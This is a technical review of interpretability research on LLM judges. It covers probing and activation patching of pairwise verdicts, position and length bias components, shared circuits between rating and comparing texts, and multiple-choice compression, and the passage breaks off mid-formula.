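A probe can show what a judge's activations contain, but not when that information starts to determine the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram examined both. They trained probes on 50 open-weight pairwise judges, then edited the activations of 41 of them during a run to see whether the verdict changed. The probes and edits both use only the input position that produces the verdict, which comes after the judge has read both responses.

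### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three levels of claim. The probes test whether a preference can be decoded, and the edits test whether the activations influence the verdict. Neither tests the third level, whether the judge used the decoded information.

A probe may be able to decode a preference from a judge's activations even if the judge doesn't use that preference to reach its verdict. Suppose the user asked for a poem, response A is a poem and response B is a long essay. The judge's activations might encode all three facts while the judge picks B for its length. A probe trained on human labels could combine the facts and pick A, but the probe would then be computing the preference itself. Changing the verdict by pushing the activations along some direction doesn't show that the judge normally uses that direction either, because a large enough push could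 work even if the activations hardly vary along it in ordinary runs.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found that information a probe could decode from GPT-OSS-20B had almost no measurable influence on the model's answers. Their questions had an unstated requirement. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or drive to a car wash needs to have the car there. The probe detected with 88% accuracy whether the requirement applied, but replacing the final-token state with one from a prompt that stated the requirement changed the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one by only −0.07. In Qwen3-14B, where the probe reached 94.5% accuracy, the same kind of patch changed the log-odds by 6.4. The patch covered only one layer and one position, so GPT-OSS-20B might still use the information elsewhere.

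Mukherjee and Sitaram found almost no correlation (0.06 across 39 judges) between the depth at which patching first changes a judge's verdict and how much a probe improves on that judge. This fits their view that the two are separate properties. It doesn't test whether the judge uses the information the probe finds.

### What the probes recover

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges' order-averaged verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The same judges reached a median of 89% on the easy part. A probe on the residual stream at the verdict position reached 84.6%.

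Length could explain much of this, since always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9% on these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed from the activations whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, against 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. Some of the signal must come from something other than those nine features, but it may reflect surface features they didn't measure.

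The gain also depends on the benchmark. In the table, the length-only classifier predicts the human label from response length, and the last column is the probe's accuracy minus the verdicts' accuracy. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Order-averaged verdicts | Residual-stream probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 | +22.3 |
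| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 | +39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 81.5 | 87.9 | +6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 | +5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 60.8 | 64.7 | +3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 | −2.7 |

The probe has little or no advantage on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts the label. Kirin's probes did better on HH-RLHF, reaching 61.5% from replies that Ouro had encoded separately, but they were trained on 32,000 pairs, while the probe here had only a small labelled set. The two results therefore don't show that putting both replies in the input makes preferences harder to read.

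Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that probes wouldn't help when a judge rates one answer at a time, because no length or position cue separates two candidates. They found no gain on two Indian-language benchmarks, each with 80 human scores. However, the judges' own ratings correlated with those scores at only −0.006 and 0.013, and the probes did no better, at 0.017 and −0.053. The judges may have been unable to do the task, so the result only weakly supports their explanation.

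The probes also transfer poorly. They beat the judges' own verdicts on only one of eight benchmarks when the test benchmark was left out of their training, although a probe trained on several datasets pooled together gained about three points. If the verdict position held a general quality score for each response in a fixed form, a probe that found it on one benchmark should work on others. Poor transfer doesn't rule out such scores, because a probe can learn a benchmark's length cue instead.

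The state these probes read can depend on both responses, as with the contrast pairs of Maiya and colleagues, so even a perfect probe would not rule out any of the four hypotheses.

### Training a chatbot on the probe's labels

The information the probe finds can be useful whether or not the judge used it. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same response pairs using a judge's verdicts, the probe and human preferences, then trained small models on each set of labels with DPO. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on held-out pairs labelled by humans.

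| Benchmark and judge | Size of trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 46.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| LLMBar, Qwen 7B | 3B | 62.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.3 |

They count the probe as better in four of the five cases. They call the other a tie because another run of the same setup showed no difference. The gain for Gemma 9B is also only 1.1 points, so the firm evidence comes mainly from LLMBar.

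The probe has one advantage in this comparison, because its training used human labels and the judge's verdicts did not. Response length alone also predicts the label on both benchmarks, so the trained models could have learned a length preference from the probe's labels and scored well on the held-out pairs for that reason. Training on a fourth set of labels, assigned by length alone, would show how much of the gain comes from this preference.

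Human labels can also improve the judge itself. Across four judges and three benchmarks, a probe trained on 256 labels raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised it to 72.4% with the same number of labels. A probe did beat full fine-tuning of one 24-billion-parameter judge, 75.3% to 65.9%, but Mukherjee and Sitaram hadn't tuned the training settings.

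### When a patch first flips the verdict

To find where the verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram patched the judge with its own activations from the opposite response order:

1. They ran the judge on a pair in one order and again with the two responses swapped.
2. At one of ten depths, they replaced the residual stream at the verdict position with the one from the swapped run. They left every other position alone.
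3. They let the remaining layers run and checked whether the verdict changed.
4. They repeated this on 8 to 12 pairs per judge. A depth counted if the verdict changed on more than half of them.
5. They recorded the shallowest depth that counted.

Across the 39 judges with a qualifying depth, the median relative depth was 0.58, or around layer 19 in a 32-layer judge. After a patch at that depth, the remaining 13 or so layers can still attend to the responses in their original order, but they usually don't restore the original verdict.

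A patch after the last layer would always reproduce the swapped run's verdict, because the output depends only on the vector at that position. The experiment therefore measures how early a patch can work. It also needs pairs where the two runs give different letters. A judge with strong position bias often gives the same letter in both orders, which could explain why two of the 41 judges never reached a majority.

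The verdict becomes readable much later. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The lens first matched the judge's final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, and this happened later than the patch on 34 of the 39 judges. A middle layer can evidently contain information that later layers can use but that can't yet be decoded with the output matrix.

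The 0.58 is approximate because the ten depths are about 0.1 apart and the number of pairs is small. If a patch at some depth had a true flip rate of 40%, it would still flip the verdict on at least five of eight pairs about 17% of the time. Recording the shallowest success also favors early depths, because a chance success there hides the results at later depths. These problems matter less for the difference between 0.58 and 0.91, which is about three steps wide and appears in most judges.

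### Why single ratings seem to settle later

Mukherjee and Sitaram report that when a judge rates a single answer against a rubric, its rating settles at a depth of 0.9 to 1.0. A pairwise verdict seems to settle earlier. This looks like evidence against scoring first, because if a judge had to finish two ratings before comparing them, its verdict should settle later than a single rating does.

But the figures may come from different measurements. The 0.58 comes from patching, and the paper doesn't specify whether the range for single ratings comes from patching or the lens. If it comes from the lens, the matching figure for pairwise verdicts is 0.91, and there is no difference to explain.

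Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, show how much the measured layer depends on the method. They studied Themis and a version of Prometheus, two 32-layer judges that rated one summary at a time. They introduced a small error into a summary, such as a wrong name, and then restored activations from the clean version. In Themis, restoring the attention output at the last position had its largest effect at layers 13 to 15, before the middle of the network. Yet the rating became readable through the lens only around layer 26, and around layer 25 in Prometheus. A single rating, like a pairwise verdict, can therefore have a causal signal many layers before it becomes readable. Vasava and Jiang patched the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks, not the whole residual stream, so their layer numbers can't be compared directly with 0.58.

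A rating also requires the judge to output a particular digit, while a pairwise verdict depends only on which response the judge finds better. Suppose a judge's internal scores are 3.9 and 3.4. It can pick the first response by subtracting the scores in the middle of the network, without turning either into a digit. To rate the first response, the same judge might need its late layers to turn 3.9 into "4". Its pairwise verdict would then settle before its rating, even though it scored each response separately.

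The ratings come from BiGGen-Bench, a rubric-based benchmark with different material from the pairwise tests. A rating also involves only one answer, so a patching experiment can't use a run with the answers swapped as its source and needs another, such as a run with a worse answer. A pairwise verdict that settles earlier than a rating is therefore not good evidence against the judge scoring each response first.

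### Two scores or a finished comparison

The patching result can't distinguish the hypotheses even if the depth is exact. Suppose that by layer 19 the verdict position holds two numbers, 1.0 for the first response and 0.6 for the second, and that layer 24 subtracts the second from the first. In the swapped run, the same position holds 0.6 and 1.0. Copying that vector into the original run changes the difference from 0.4 to −0.4, and the verdict flips.

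If the judge instead compared the responses while reading the second one, the verdict position would receive only the finished comparison, which is 0.4 in the original run and −0.4 in the swapped run. The patch would still flip the verdict at the same layer, because it replaces the whole vector, whether that vector holds two scores or one difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons why a patching result can be ambiguous. A patch carries the results of everything the model computed upstream in the source run, and patching traces whatever differs between the two prompts. Swapping the responses changes the position of every word in both. The copied vector could therefore carry scores, a comparison, or just a record of which response came first, which later layers use to look up the better one.

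The patch also can't show when the judge compares the responses. The judge might finish the comparison at layer 8, over the tokens of the second response, and attention might move the result to the verdict position only at layer 19. The experiment would still give a depth of about 0.58, because it measures when decisive information reaches the verdict position.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) documents such a delay in a simpler choice, between the labels "short-term" and "long-term". Patches at the words naming the options had effects in layers 12 to 26. Patches at the final position had no detectable effect through layer 19, but recovered about 80% of the original difference between the answers by layer 27. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), three models had to complete a sentence with the right noun,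 and the effective place to patch likewise shifted from the noun itself in early layers to the final token in late ones.

Path patching, which lets a change reach only a chosen part of the network, could separate some of the hypotheses. Researchers would replace the first response but hold the states over the second response fixed, so the change could reach the verdict position only directly. Suppose the replacement lowers the first response's score from 1.0 to 0.2, and the second response's score is 0.6. With patching, the log-odds fall from 0.4 to −0.4. If the second response would score 0.9 after the weaker first response, an ordinary run with the replacement gives −0.7, and the further drop of 0.3 comes through the second response's tokens.

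If the two results matched across many pairs, the judge probably wouldn't need to assess the second response in light of the first. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the second response's positions can also store information about the first. Mukherjee and Sitaram patched only the verdict position in their depth experiment, so it doesn't provide this test. Some studies of multiple-choice prompts come closer to it by patching the states over one candidate.

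### Position heads and a length direction

Each attention layer contains several heads, which move different information between positions. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the heads most involved in position bias, the bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their effect isn't specific to one set of responses.

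We would expect this if part of the offset b is computed separately from the assessment of quality. If the judge also scores each response separately, then, more specifically, switching off the heads should leave the averaged preference unchanged. Suppose the log-odds for the first response are 1.1 with A first and 0.3 with B first, so b is 0.7 and the averaged preference for A is 0.4. If switching off the heads only lowers b to 0.4, the log-odds become 0.8 and 0.0, and the averaged preference is still 0.4. If the averaged preference changed too, those heads would also carry information about the responses. A smaller bias gap alone doesn't show which of these happened.

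If the first response is always called A, these heads might favour the letter instead of the position. Testing them with the labels reversed, so that the first response is called B, would help separate the two explanations. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found a similar problem with heads linked to social bias. Within a fixed prompt, the label for an unfair answer almost coincided with the presence of a word for a protected group, so the head rankings could reflect either one. In one arithmetic case from *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), switching off a head damaged a Qwen model's answers. Restoring the activations over the answer repaired all of the damage, while restoring those over the prompt repaired only 2%, so the head was adjusting the answer's probabilities rather than processing the question.

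The reduction could also understate how much these heads normally do. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when others stop working. In one study, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Measuring only each component's direct contribution to the verdict would place the source of a judge's bias too late in the network. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared these contributions with the effect of disabling each component and found a correlation of only 0.31. Direct contributions peaked at layer 30, but disabling components had the most effect at layer 18. About 82% of the bias effect travelled through later components, more of it through feed-forward networks than through attention.

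Mukherjee and Sitaram found directions in the residual stream that carry length bias. Removing them changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight reversal, but did not change the judges' agreement with human labels. Removing the bias was therefore not enough to make the judges express the preferences that the probes could detect.

A judge can favor an answer for its length without comparing it to another. Xu and colleagues used judges that rated one answer at a time, and they could also raise and lower the scores by steering along a direction for verbosity. A pairwise judge could score each response separately, with length counting in both scores, and then subtract one score from the other. It could also detect directly which response is longer. Removing the verbosity direction would reduce the length bias in both cases.

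### Predicting a flip from one order

The verdict position also contains information about whether the judge would prefer the same response if the order were swapped. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes to predict this from a single run. The judges wrote brief reasoning and a confidence score before each verdict on 534 pairs from JudgeBench.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair that flips above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The combined baseline uses the log-odds, the judge's choice, its stated confidence and the response lengths.

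| Judge | Pairs that flip | Probe | Combined baseline | Log-odds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.518 |

The baseline's poor results are evidence against separate scoring with one fixed offset b. Under that model, if L(A,B) is the log-odds in the first order, the log-odds in the second order must equal 2b − L(A,B). If b is 0.7, the preferred response changes exactly when L(A,B) is between 0 and 1.4. One run would then be enough to predict every flip, and the combined baseline has the information to learn this rule. Randomness doesn't explain the baseline's errors, because repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts.

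A single fixed offset therefore doesn't describe these judges' final log-odds. The judges could still be scoring each response separately if the offset b varies between questions. The written reasoning is a larger problem, because the judge writes it anew after each swap and the log-odds mostly reflect it. A better test would ask for an immediate verdict, without written reasoning, on many pairs of responses to the same question, then check whether the log-odds from one order predict which verdicts flip when the order is swapped.

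## Whether rating one text and comparing two use the same components

If a judge scores each response before comparing them, the attention heads and feed-forward networks it uses to rate one text should also contribute when it compares two. Researchers can check this by patching a model under both kinds of prompt and seeing whether the same components affect its output. The closest published experiment uses search results instead of chatbot responses.

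### One document or two

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a search query with either one document or two. In the pointwise prompt, they asked whether the document answered the query, and in the pairwise prompt, whether the first document was more relevant than the second. Both prompts required a yes or no answer.

The 100 queries came from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and passages. Each query had one document people had marked as relevant and one irrelevant document from the top 100 results of a keyword search. Patching needs one run where the right answer is yes and one where it is no. The pointwise prompt contained the relevant document in the "yes" run and the irrelevant one in the "no" run. The pairwise prompt contained both documents in both runs, with the relevant one first only in the "yes" run.

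Liu and colleagues copied one component's output from the "yes" run into the "no" run and measured how much of the difference between the runs this restored. Suppose the model's raw output for "yes" minus its raw output for "no" is 4.0 in the "yes" run and −2.0 in the "no" run, a difference of 6.0. If the patch raises the −2.0 to 0.1, it has restored 2.1 of the 6.0, an effect of 0.35.

The effective place to patch moved through the prompt as the layers went on, in much the same way under both prompts:

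1. In the early layers, patches over the documents did the most. Under the pairwise prompt, patching the feed-forward network in layer 0 had an effect of 0.64. So early in the model, this is close to replacing the text itself.
2. In the middle layers, patches over the instruction had large effects, and those over the query also mattered.
3. From layer 15 onward, patches over the documents, query and instruction did almost nothing, while patches at the last token began to work. Attention at the last token had its largest effect at layer 15 under both prompts, 0.35 in the pointwise case.

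Layer 15 of 32 is about halfway through the network, a little before the point, 58% of the way through, where Mukherjee and Sitaram first flipped pairwise verdicts. Liu and colleagues found similar stages in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and on a second set of questions.

Few of Llama's 1,024 attention heads had much effect at the last token. Two stood out, head 4 in layer 15 and head 1 in layer 31. When Liu and colleagues converted the layer 31 head's output directly into words, "yes" or "no" consistently scored highest, so this head probably helps produce the answer. The layer 15 head's output didn't correspond to any clear word, and they suggest it guides later layers.

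Other heads, including head 11 in layer 8 and heads 1 and 2 in layer 10, seem to connect the query to the documents. Across heads, the effect of patching a head's output at the query tokens correlated with the effect of patching only its attention from the query to the documents, at 0.65 for the pointwise prompt and 0.82 for the pairwise one. But no single head had an effect much above 0.1.

### How much the two prompts overlap

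To measure the similarity, Liu and colleagues ranked the 32 layers by effect under each prompt and compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 0 for rankings with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. For attention, the overlap was above 0.5 at every position except the documents. For feed-forward networks, it was close to 0.8 at the last token and lower elsewhere.

Two random orderings of 32 layers would score about 0.1, so the similarity isn't due to chance. But the score puts most of its weight on the top of the ranking. With the setting used here, two rankings that agreed on the top layer and little else would score about 0.52, so a score just above 0.5 may mean only that both prompts had the same most important layer. The score also compares whole layers, and each Llama layer contains 32 heads, so the two prompts could depend on different heads within the same layer.

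The low overlap over the documents may result from the experiment's design rather than from a lack of separate scoring. A pointwise patch replaces an irrelevant document with a relevant one, while a pairwise patch swaps two documents that both runs contain. The query also came after the documents, so the causal mask prevented the model from assessing relevance while processing the documents' tokens. A response judge usually gets the question first, so it can start assessing a response while processing that response's tokens.

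The high overlap at the last token has a similar problem, because both prompts asked for a yes or a no. In a pilot experiment, Liu and colleagues had the model answer "document A" or "document B" instead. The results for the early layers changed little, but those for the late layers at the last token changed considerably. Some of the overlap there must therefore come from the shared answer words.

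They also switched off the most important heads at each position by replacing their outputs with average values. The table gives the F1 score for relevance judgments and a ranking score. The keyword search whose results the model reordered had a ranking score of 0.51.

| Heads switched off | F1, pointwise | F1, pairwise | Ranking, pointwise | Ranking, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
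| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Top 20 over the documents | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 over the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 over the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| All four sets | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Switching off all four sets of heads, less than a tenth of the total, left the model performing no better than chance under both prompts. This would be stronger evidence of shared components if the same heads were switched off under both prompts, but Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they selected the heads separately for each prompt. Switching off heads at the last token, which the model needs to produce any answer, reduced performance the most. Switching off heads over the documents, where a separate assessment of each text might begin, had little effect. Liu and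 colleagues suggest that other components hold the same information and compensate.

### The same flow without relevance

A follow-up study suggests that the movement from early positions to the last token isn't specific to assessing relevance. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) kept the query and documents fixed and changed only a description of the model's role. For example, they described the model as a capable search assistant in the positive version and an unreliable one in the negative version. They then patched activations from the positive version into the negative one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with both pointwise and pairwise prompts.

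The position where patching had an effect again moved from the words that differed, partly through the instruction in the middle layers, to the last token. Patching the query and documents had almost no effect. Whatever the task, a model has to bring the information that decides its answer to the last token, so two tasks can show the same stages without sharing a method of assessment.

The heads were less similar. With the pointwise role descriptions, head 24 in layer 14 had the largest effect at the last token (0.12), rather than either of the two heads that stood out in the relevance study. Individual heads may therefore be more informative than layers, although the prompts in the two studies also differed in wording.

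The role descriptions also affected rankings differently under the two prompts. With pointwise prompts, every positive description led to better rankings than every negative one. With pairwise prompts, some negative descriptions matched or beat positive ones. If the model used the same relevance scores under both prompts, one might expect the descriptions to affect the rankings more similarly, though a role could also change how the model compares two scores.

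### Tracing a circuit for ratings

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Feldhus and colleagues, looks for shared components across five rating tasks and five models: Gemma-3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B. They traced edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. A set of edges that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit.

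Testing every edge by patching would take far too many runs. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on one of the tasks. Edge attribution patching estimates all of their effects together:

1. Run the model on a text that deserves a high rating and on one that deserves a low rating, and record each component's output S. One run is the clean run and the other the corrupted run.
2. Compute the model's expected rating, the average of the ratings 1 to 5 weighted by their probabilities.
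3. Calculate the gradient ∇R, which gives the change in the expected rating for a small change in the input to each receiving component.
4. Score each edge as (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R.

If the difference in S is (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, so restoring that edge should raise the expected rating by about 0.8. This estimate assumes the rating changes linearly, so Feldhus and colleagues checked it by restoring the highest-scoring edges. They used a version of the method that also follows edges between different token positions.

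In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Restoring random edges recovered almost none of it. The exceptions were Gemma-3-12B, whose recovery stayed near zero on RewardBench and Yelp reviews, and Llama-3.1-8B, which recovered more slowly on MultiNLI, a test of logical inference, and reached only about 40% on Yelp.

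The failure on RewardBench matters most for response judges, because RewardBench is the only one of the five tasks that uses chatbot responses. But Gemma-3-27B needed only five edges on RewardBench, so a compact circuit for rating responses is possible, even though this method doesn't find one in every model.

None of the prompts asks the model to choose between two texts.

| Task | Text in the prompt | What the model rates from 1 to 5 |
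|---|---|---|
| CoLA | One sentence | Whether it is grammatical |
| Yelp | One review | How positive it is |
| RewardBench | A user's prompt and one response | How helpful and aligned the response is |
| MultiNLI | A premise and a hypothesis | How logically consistent the hypothesis is |
| STS-B | Two sentences | How similar their meanings are |

RewardBench's data consists of chosen and rejected responses, and Feldhus and colleagues describe it as a pairwise preference task. But they put the two responses in separate prompts, so the model never receives them together.

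### The Latent Evaluator

For each task, Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit using a prompt that asks for a category, such as "yes" or "no", instead of a number. They call the part that both circuits share the Latent Evaluator. The remaining format-specific branches turn the assessment into a rating or a category. For CoLA in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the category circuit.

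The tasks also shared components with each other. In Gemma-3-12B, 61.0% of all the components in either the CoLA circuit or the MultiNLI circuit were in both. If each circuit had 100 components, about 76 would be shared. CoLA involves rating one sentence and MultiNLI involves relating two, but their overlap was about the same as the 62.3% between MultiNLI and STS-B, which both involve relating two sentences.

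However, the same component can have different functions in different tasks. Feldhus and colleagues found that in CoLA, head 9 in layer 20 moves information from the end of the sentence and the start of the instruction to later parts of the instruction. In STS-B, it picks out words in the second sentence that differ in meaning from the first, and sends the result to the parts of the circuit that produce the answer. A count of shared components would include this head, even though it compares texts in only one of the tasks.

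Several other heads in the STS-B circuit also pass information mainly from the second sentence, and little directly from the first. This would happen if the model compares the sentences at the second one's tokens, as one-sided comparison predicts for a judge. But a judge could choose the better of two responses by scoring each one separately, and no model could calculate similarity that way, because similarity is a relation between two sentences.

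The feed-forward components can serve an even wider range of functions, because the method treats each layer's entire feed-forward network as a single component. In Gemma-3-12B, many of the strongest features Feldhus and colleagues found inside these networks on CoLA signalled only that the next token would be a number. Any two rating prompts could share such features, even if the model was rating different things.

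### Removing the shared components

Feldhus and colleagues then tested whether the Latent Evaluator is specific to judging. They combined its components across CoLA, MultiNLI and STS-B, set their outputs to zero and gave the models factual questions. As a control, they did the same with random sets of components of the same size and type. The table shows percentage accuracy on four-option questions about clinical knowledge.

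| Model | Components removed | Unmodified | Latent Evaluator removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 feed-forward networks | 78 | 48 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 feed-forward networks | 76 | 47 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 feed-forward networks | 79 | 18 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 feed-forward networks | 88 | 85 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 feed-forward networks | 79 | 82 | 80.0 |

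The paper concludes that the Latent Evaluator is a specialised module in every model except Gemma-3-12B, because removing it did less harm to factual knowledge than removing a random set of components. But removing it still lowered the factual knowledge scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by about 30 points. The random sets came from anywhere outside the Latent Evaluator, so some may have included early layers that every task needs. Random sets from the same depths as the Latent Evaluator would be a fairer control. In Gemma-3-27B, removing either the Latent Evaluator or a random set made almost no difference, so the result can't show that the Latent Evaluator is more specialised.

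The models' ratings collapsed when Feldhus and colleagues disrupted the Latent Evaluator's edges one after another. According to the appendix, however, this experiment used a different edit, replacing activations with those from a text that deserves the opposite rating. This can push a rating in the wrong direction, while setting outputs to zero only removes information, so the damage to ratings isn't directly comparable to the damage to factual knowledge.

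Gemma-3-12B's three shared heads are in its last three layers. Removing these heads lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 63%, on abstract algebra from 47% to 29% and on physics from 52% to 38%. Removing three random heads had no effect. The model therefore uses some of its "evaluator" heads to answer multiple-choice questions, which don't involve rating a text. Removing the three shared heads barely affected performance on yes-or-no questions or simple factual recall, so the model doesn't need them for every kind of answer.

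As another check, Feldhus and colleagues traced the components that the models use to verify factual claims and to answer StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. With 200 edges per circuit, the claim-checking circuit included 78% to 92% of the Latent Evaluator in Gemma-3-12B and 49% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the number of examples. The StrategyQA circuit included 82% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B. A random set would have included about 5%.

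Feldhus and colleagues suggest that StrategyQA itself requires the model to evaluate something. The Latent Evaluator could equally be a set of components for answering questions in general. Either way, if the model used these components for two response-judging prompts, that wouldn't show that it scores responses in both cases.

### Moving an assessment between formats

If the Latent Evaluator encodes an assessment that doesn't depend on the answer format, copying its activations into a prompt with a different format should transfer that assessment. Feldhus and colleagues copied its activations from a prompt where the model gave a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt about a poor text. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "yes" on all 84 RewardBench examples and to the positive label on 99.1% of MultiNLI examples. The model never output "5", so the copied activations carried something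 more general than a particular digit.

The transfer was much less reliable in the other models. On RewardBench, it changed 41.2% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.3% in Gemma-3-27B, though the Gemma figure comes from at most 26 examples. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed 96.8% of answers on STS-B but only 0.7% on MultiNLI. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the format-specific branches, but acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activations might also depend on the format.

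They also steered the models by adding the average difference between activations for high-rated and low-rated texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, a direction calculated from grammatical and ungrammatical sentences raised the average MultiNLI rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In a control on Gemma-3-12B, random directions of equal size lowered the ratings.

Steering may be closer to forcing a high number than to improving the assessment. After steering, the standard deviation of Qwen's ratings fell from 1.53 to 0.05, and the model gave almost every example a 5. Directions from yes-or-no prompts also failed to raise numerical ratings on STS-B. A direction for "high rating" would produce both results. To adapt the test to pairwise judging, researchers would add the direction only over the tokens of one response and check whether the judge came to prefer that response. Adding it at the last token could just make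 a particular answer word more likely.

### Surface cues with only one answer

Rating and comparing could also share a sensitivity to irrelevant cues. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues added such cues to single answers, which judges scored from 1 to 10. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points.

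The cues also shifted the judge's internal state. At layer 25, the final-token states for ordinary answers formed a tight cluster, and those for most answers with added cues fell well outside it. Different cues shifted the state in different directions. So a pairwise judge's bias towards a popular-looking response, like length bias, is no evidence that it compares the responses.

Researchers would learn more from shared biases if they measured their size. Suppose a negative reviewer note lowers a response's score by 0.5 when the judge reads that response alone. If the pairwise judge scores responses separately on the same scale, adding the note to response A should lower the log-odds L(A,B) by 0.5 for every B. If the drop is 0.2 against a weak response and 0.9 against a strong one, the judge is probably weighing the note in light of the other response, provided the log-odds aren't near a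 limit.

### Separating a scorer from a general output stage

Separate scoring predicts that rating one text and comparing two share components, but so do the other hypotheses. Under one-sided comparison, the judge scores the first response alone and could do so with the components it uses to rate a single text. Even a judge that interleaves encoding and comparison has to read an instruction, move its decision to the last token and turn it into a word, as it does when rating one text. A large overlap therefore supports separate scoring only if these general steps can't explain it.

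To test whether the overlap is specific to evaluating responses, researchers can trace a third circuit for an unrelated question with the same answer format, as Feldhus and colleagues did with factual questions. Suppose the circuits for rating and comparing responses share 60% of their components, but each also shares 55% with the circuit for a factual question. Most of the overlap would then probably consist of general-purpose components. If each shared only 20% with the factual circuit, the case for a common scorer would be much stronger.

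Vasava and Jiang found that in the summary judge Themis, the heads with the most effect on the rating were in layers 10 and 11, about a third of the way through the network. That is too early for a stage that only chooses the answer word. If the same heads also affected the verdict when a judge compared two summaries, a general output stage would be a poor explanation for the overlap.

Researchers could then switch those heads off at the tokens of one response at a time. Suppose this lowers B's score from 0.6 to 0.1. If the judge scores the responses separately, L(A,B) should rise by 0.5 whatever response A is. If the size of the change depends on A, the heads are probably doing more than scoring B. The test would miss a judge that scores each response only after both have ended, because those scores would form at later token positions.

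## Compression first and comparison later in multiple-choice prompts

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) argues that across 14 decoder-only models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the model first compresses the whole prompt into a shared state and then compares the candidate answers in later layers. Even if rating and comparing shared every component, that wouldn't show when a model compares two texts.

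If response judges worked the same way, researchers would know roughly where in the network to look for the comparison. The compression is well documented but has a simpler explanation, and the evidence for a later comparison is weaker.

### Token covariance maps

A token covariance map shows how the states at different token positions relate to each other, for one prompt at one layer. Eliasof builds it in three steps:

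1. Arrange the residual stream as a table H, with one row for each of the T tokens and one column for each of the D numbers in a state.
2. Subtract the average row from every row, which gives H̃.
3. Multiply each pair of rows number by number and average the products, so that C = H̃H̃ᵀ/D.

An entry of C is large and positive when two tokens differ from the average in the same direction, and close to zero when their differences are unrelated.

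The effective rank measures how many directions the map really uses. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

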